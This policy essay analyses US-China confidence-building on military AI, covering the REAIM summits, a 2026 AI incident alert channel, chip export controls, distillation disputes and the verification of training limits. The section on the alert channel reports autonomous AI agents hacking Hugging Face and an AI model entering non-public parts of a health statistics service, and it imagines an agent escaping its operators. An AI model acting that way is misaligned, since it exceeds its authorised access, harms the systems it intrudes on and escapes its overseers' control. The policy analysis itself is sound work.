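The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise to test their systems rigorously and to train the people who use them. They also promise to put senior officials in charge of reviewing the most consequential uses, such as weapons, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and includes no way to check whether states keep these promises.

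More than 50 states, most of them American allies and partners, have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. It may help the states that endorsed it, since allied forces that fight together need to know how each other's systems were tested. But those governments had little reason to fear one another. The United States also gave up very little, because the Pentagon already had similar rules. The February draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that commitment from the November version.

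A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has included China from the start. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China were among about 60 governments that supported a "call to action" too general to require any government to change anything. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "blueprint for action", which mentioned human control over nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

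Support may have fallen partly because the texts became more demanding. The change of government in Washington probably mattered at least as much, since the Trump administration opposes most international rules on AI. The only REAIM text that both the United States and China have accepted is the vaguest of the three.

### Rules for behaviour that others can see

*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes a long list of confidence-building measures for military AI. The most promising is an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972. It would govern what crewless ships and aircraft do when they meet another country's forces. A captain can see whether a drone ship is keeping its distance without knowing what program it runs, so checking compliance would not require either country to disclose secret software.

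The two countries have already had an incident of this kind. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while an American survey ship waited nearby to recover it. China returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt, which is part of the difficulty, since a captain who would never board a crewed vessel may be willing to pick up a drone. An agreement could specify who answers the radio for a crewless ship, how close it may come to other vessels, and whether another navy may recover one that seems to be adrift.

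Annual reviews might work better for autonomous vehicles than they did for Soviet captains, because a navy that accepted a complaint could correct the software once and change the behaviour of every vehicle that used it. That uniformity is also a danger, because a flaw would appear in all of them at once.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas. The markings would work much like the lights ships show at night to tell others what they are doing. Banning only autonomous vehicles from an area would depend on honest marking, so a ban on all crewless vehicles would be easier to police, though it would also keep out harmless remote-controlled ones.

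These rules would cover only peacetime encounters, not how either side used its drones in a war. Like the 1972 agreement, they would also depend on both navies wanting to avoid the same accident, but seizing or blocking a drone is a fairly safe way for China to discourage American vessels from approaching its coast.

### US-China talks from Geneva to Washington

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

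In November 2024, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most specific statement about military AI that the two governments have jointly accepted. It was probably easy to accept, since neither leader would want a machine to make that decision. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could comply with it and still order a launch because of a false warning of incoming missiles from an AI system.

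The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as one of the results but gave no date. The United States had made no similar announcement by the time CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and wrote that the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

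On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

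The U.S. and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's announcement still used "AI".

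The difference in names may be only branding. But if American officials thought the channel was for accidents with the most advanced models, while Chinese officials thought it covered any AI system, they would disagree about which accidents to report.

The governments also described the purpose of dialogue differently. In its account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, China spoke of preventing "misuse and abuse" and keeping AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. He was probably addressing critics at home as much as Beijing, but he would presumably count an inspectorate for AI training as global governance.

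According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That memorandum would be a natural place for any rules on encounters between drones.

### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said the Americans wanted to discuss human authority over important decisions and checks on advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list those subjects.

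Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which officials could perhaps count as the promised exchange. But Bessent did not mention a session of the dialogue when he described the trip the next day, and neither did Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If officials met separately, it is unclear what they agreed on.

Accounts of what the two presidents agreed on in Shenzhen differ. Bessent told CNBC that both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It attributed this call to Xi alone and did not mention military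 decisions.

If China confirmed Bessent's version, the commitment would cover far more of warfare than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it would still be very easy to keep. A general who orders an offensive and then lets drones choose every target has been "involved" in launching it. An outside observer could almost never show that a government had broken such a promise, so keeping it would do little to earn trust.

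Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### An alert channel with no threshold

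The channel for AI incidents is a confidence-building measure in the ordinary sense. Lonergan notes that it limits neither country's AI and has no means of verification or enforcement. According to EconoTimes, the governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or how the side receiving an alert should respond.

Events in 2026 show why the definition matters. In July, according to Lim and Kok, about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month earlier, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, EconoTimes reported. Nobody has said whether accidents like these would require a message to Beijing. An agent that escapes its operators could also break into a Chinese network, and Chinese officials would have to work out whether Washington had ordered it.

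Suppose AI agents running on American servers get into a Chinese power company's systems, and officials in Beijing think there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack is deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would respond to 80 per cent of accidents by sending an alert with enough technical detail to help the Chinese block the agents. If the attack were deliberate, it would send such an alert only 10 per cent of the time, because the details would help to stop the attack. By Bayes' rule, an alert should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack is deliberate to about 5 per cent, and silence should raise it to 66 per cent.

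Like Johnson's hotline message about the *Liberty*, the alert is informative because the recipient can check it. A bare statement that the attack was an accident would be much less informative.

The American government also has to know about the accident. If companies reported only half of their accidents to it in time, it could send alerts after 40 per cent of accidents instead of 80, and silence would then raise Beijing's estimate only to 39 per cent. Lim and Kok point out that the plan has no role for private companies, although they build and run nearly all of the most capable models. A domestic rule requiring companies to report such accidents within hours would therefore make the channel much more useful, and each government could adopt one without the other's consent.

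A low threshold would produce frequent alerts about companies' mistakes. Each alert would reveal something about a model, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold might leave the channel unused for years, leaving nobody practised at using it when it was needed. Regular test messages would help keep people in practice, as they did on the 1963 hotline.

Hotlines would not help if one side decided not to answer. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An AI accident might leave even less time to respond, since software can do a lot of damage in the hours that Chinese leaders may need to agree on a reply.

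### Chips, copied models and spying

Chinese distrust begins with American efforts to limit China's supply of advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best American chip China can buy is Nvidia's H200, which is no longer the company's most advanced and requires a licence. Bessent said the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne.

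China may find it harder to separate limits on AI training from American export controls. If the United States is already trying to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, a proposal to limit training by counting chips can look like part of the same policy. China's regulator raised concerns with Nvidia in 2025 that American chips contain hidden tracking features, and such concerns make it easier to suspect a monitoring device.

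The main new American complaint is about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok reported. At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Both replies could be sincere, since distillation is common in the industry and not itself illegal, and officials can defend the technique while denying that anyone organised a campaign.

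Distillation would also make a limit on training compute in a later agreement less effective, because a company that learns from a stronger model's answers can get more ability out of the same compute. An American official who believes that Chinese companies copy models this way will be wary of any joint test in which Chinese researchers question an American model.

Each government also suspects the other of using the technology, and the talks, for spying. Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks. According to CSIS, Trump said after the Beijing summit that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had talked about American ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have argued for AI safety talks partly because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.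 This is a sensible way to win support for the talks in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read the argument, and it may add to their suspicion.

Warm relations between the two presidents have not removed any of these complaints. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

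### How China describes mutual trust

China's official writing on arms control tends to blame distrust on the stronger state's pursuit of superiority. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and undermine "strategic mutual trust". It called on countries, and major powers in particular, to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The State Council's 2025 white paper, which puts openness about intentions first, made a similar argument about nuclear weapons.

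The American sequence is roughly the reverse. Lonergan quotes Bessent describing the purpose of the alert system as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In Bessent's view, information comes first and confidence follows. Chinese officials may see a request for information from a stronger rival that is also restricting their access to chips as a request to expose a weakness.

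Both positions are partly self-interested. The country that is behind has more to hide and wants the leader to slow down, while the leader wants to know how far behind the other is. If China overtook the United States in AI, the two countries might well switch positions.

China is more flexible in practice than its doctrine suggests. Beijing accepted the incident channel while the disputes over chips, distillation and Taiwan were unresolved. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first, only to recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told them that the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". The two views are compatible if Sun means alerts and Chen means limits.

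Even the modest talks may depend on wider politics. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations, according to Xinhua. In 2024, China halted nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with AI talks. Losing the incident channel would be especially dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, when an AI accident would look most like an attack.

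### Where the talks could start

One proposal is to confine talks to risks that both governments share, such as criminals using AI to attack computer networks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even these, according to EconoTimes. Such talks require little trust because neither side has to restrict its own AI in return. They also fit the finding by Harack and colleagues that states can already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks.

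The United States and China could exchange warnings about AI for ten years without learning how to check a training run. Talks on shared risks might improve relations and help officials get to know each other, but they would not by themselves produce a verification method that both sides accepted.

Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, favour dialogue on specific dangers while the United States keeps up pressure on China. This approach appeals to Washington because it can hold the talks without giving up its lead in chips, and could later offer to relax chip controls in exchange for a limit on AI training. That exchange is impossible for now because the two governments have kept chip controls out of their AI talks.

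Export controls on chips have mixed effects on verification. If China has fewer advanced chips, it has less computing power for a large secret training run. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s "as they try to build out their own chip stack", though he thought they were probably many years behind. The more chips China makes, the harder it would be for inspectors to establish how many it has.

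The Safe AI Forum and IFP want work on verification to begin now, before the two governments have agreed on anything to verify. The best argument for this is that serious preparation will take about five years, as Harack and colleagues expect. If Washington and Beijing decided in 2029 that they wanted a limit on training, and serious work began only then, they would have to wait until about 2034. If the work had begun in 2027, they would have to wait until about 2032. A frightening accident could make both governments want a deal within weeks, long before the verification instruments were ready.

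Engineers may well spend those years building equipment for an agreement that never comes, or for a limit that no longer matters. But the research costs little compared with what either country spends on AI, and it can go ahead before either government has decided that it wants a limit.

The three proposals can mostly be pursued together. Officials can discuss shared risks while engineers test monitors, and the United States can keep its chip controls throughout, though it would have to exempt the few chips and instruments that joint tests need.

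### Steps that would make later checking easier

The possible next steps differ a lot in what they would contribute to a later agreement.

| Step | What it would expose | What it would make easier |
|---|---|---|
| Define a reportable incident, with examples | Very little | Telling whether a missing alert broke the rules |
| Hold regular drills on the channel | Who answers and how quickly | Getting an explanation before reacting |
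| Include technical details in alerts | Some data about a company's model and network | Judging a rival's evidence |
| Measure the same small training run in both countries | How well each side's chips perform | Setting error margins for declared training runs |
| Try to defeat each other's monitoring devices | Some ways of evading them | Agreeing on equipment |

The two sides could reasonably use the next round of the dialogue to define incidents and practise alerts. This would require hardly any trust, and without it the channel will probably fail the first time it is needed. It would do little for verification beyond getting both sides used to precise definitions.

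Alerts would contribute more if they included technical details. Engineers in each country would regularly compare the other's data on AI accidents with their own observations. They could ask about specific discrepancies, and matching data would be some evidence that the other side reports honestly, though only about the accidents it chose to report. Incomplete alerts might eventually become an argument for inspections, as incomplete notices of military exercises did in the 1980s, though agreement on inspections then also took a change of leadership in Moscow.

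A limit on training compute would depend mostly on the last two steps in the table, the two that officials have not yet discussed publicly. Unofficial researchers could start on them with a small model of no commercial value, as American and Soviet scientists did with seismometers. The two governments would at least have to let the researchers travel and use the equipment.

More declarations about human control would do the least to build confidence, because nobody can check the general ones, and an accusation that a rival had broken one would be almost impossible to settle. They may still be worth having, since a leader's promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons gives officers an argument against automating them.

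Each government could also prepare without the other. It could keep an accurate register of the advanced chips in its own country, starting with those already installed. It could require its AI companies to keep the code, logs and some of the snapshots from their largest training runs, and to publish a cryptographic commitment to them. If the two countries ever reached an agreement, inspectors could use these records to check some of the training done before it was signed, though they would still have to repeat parts of that training to test the records.
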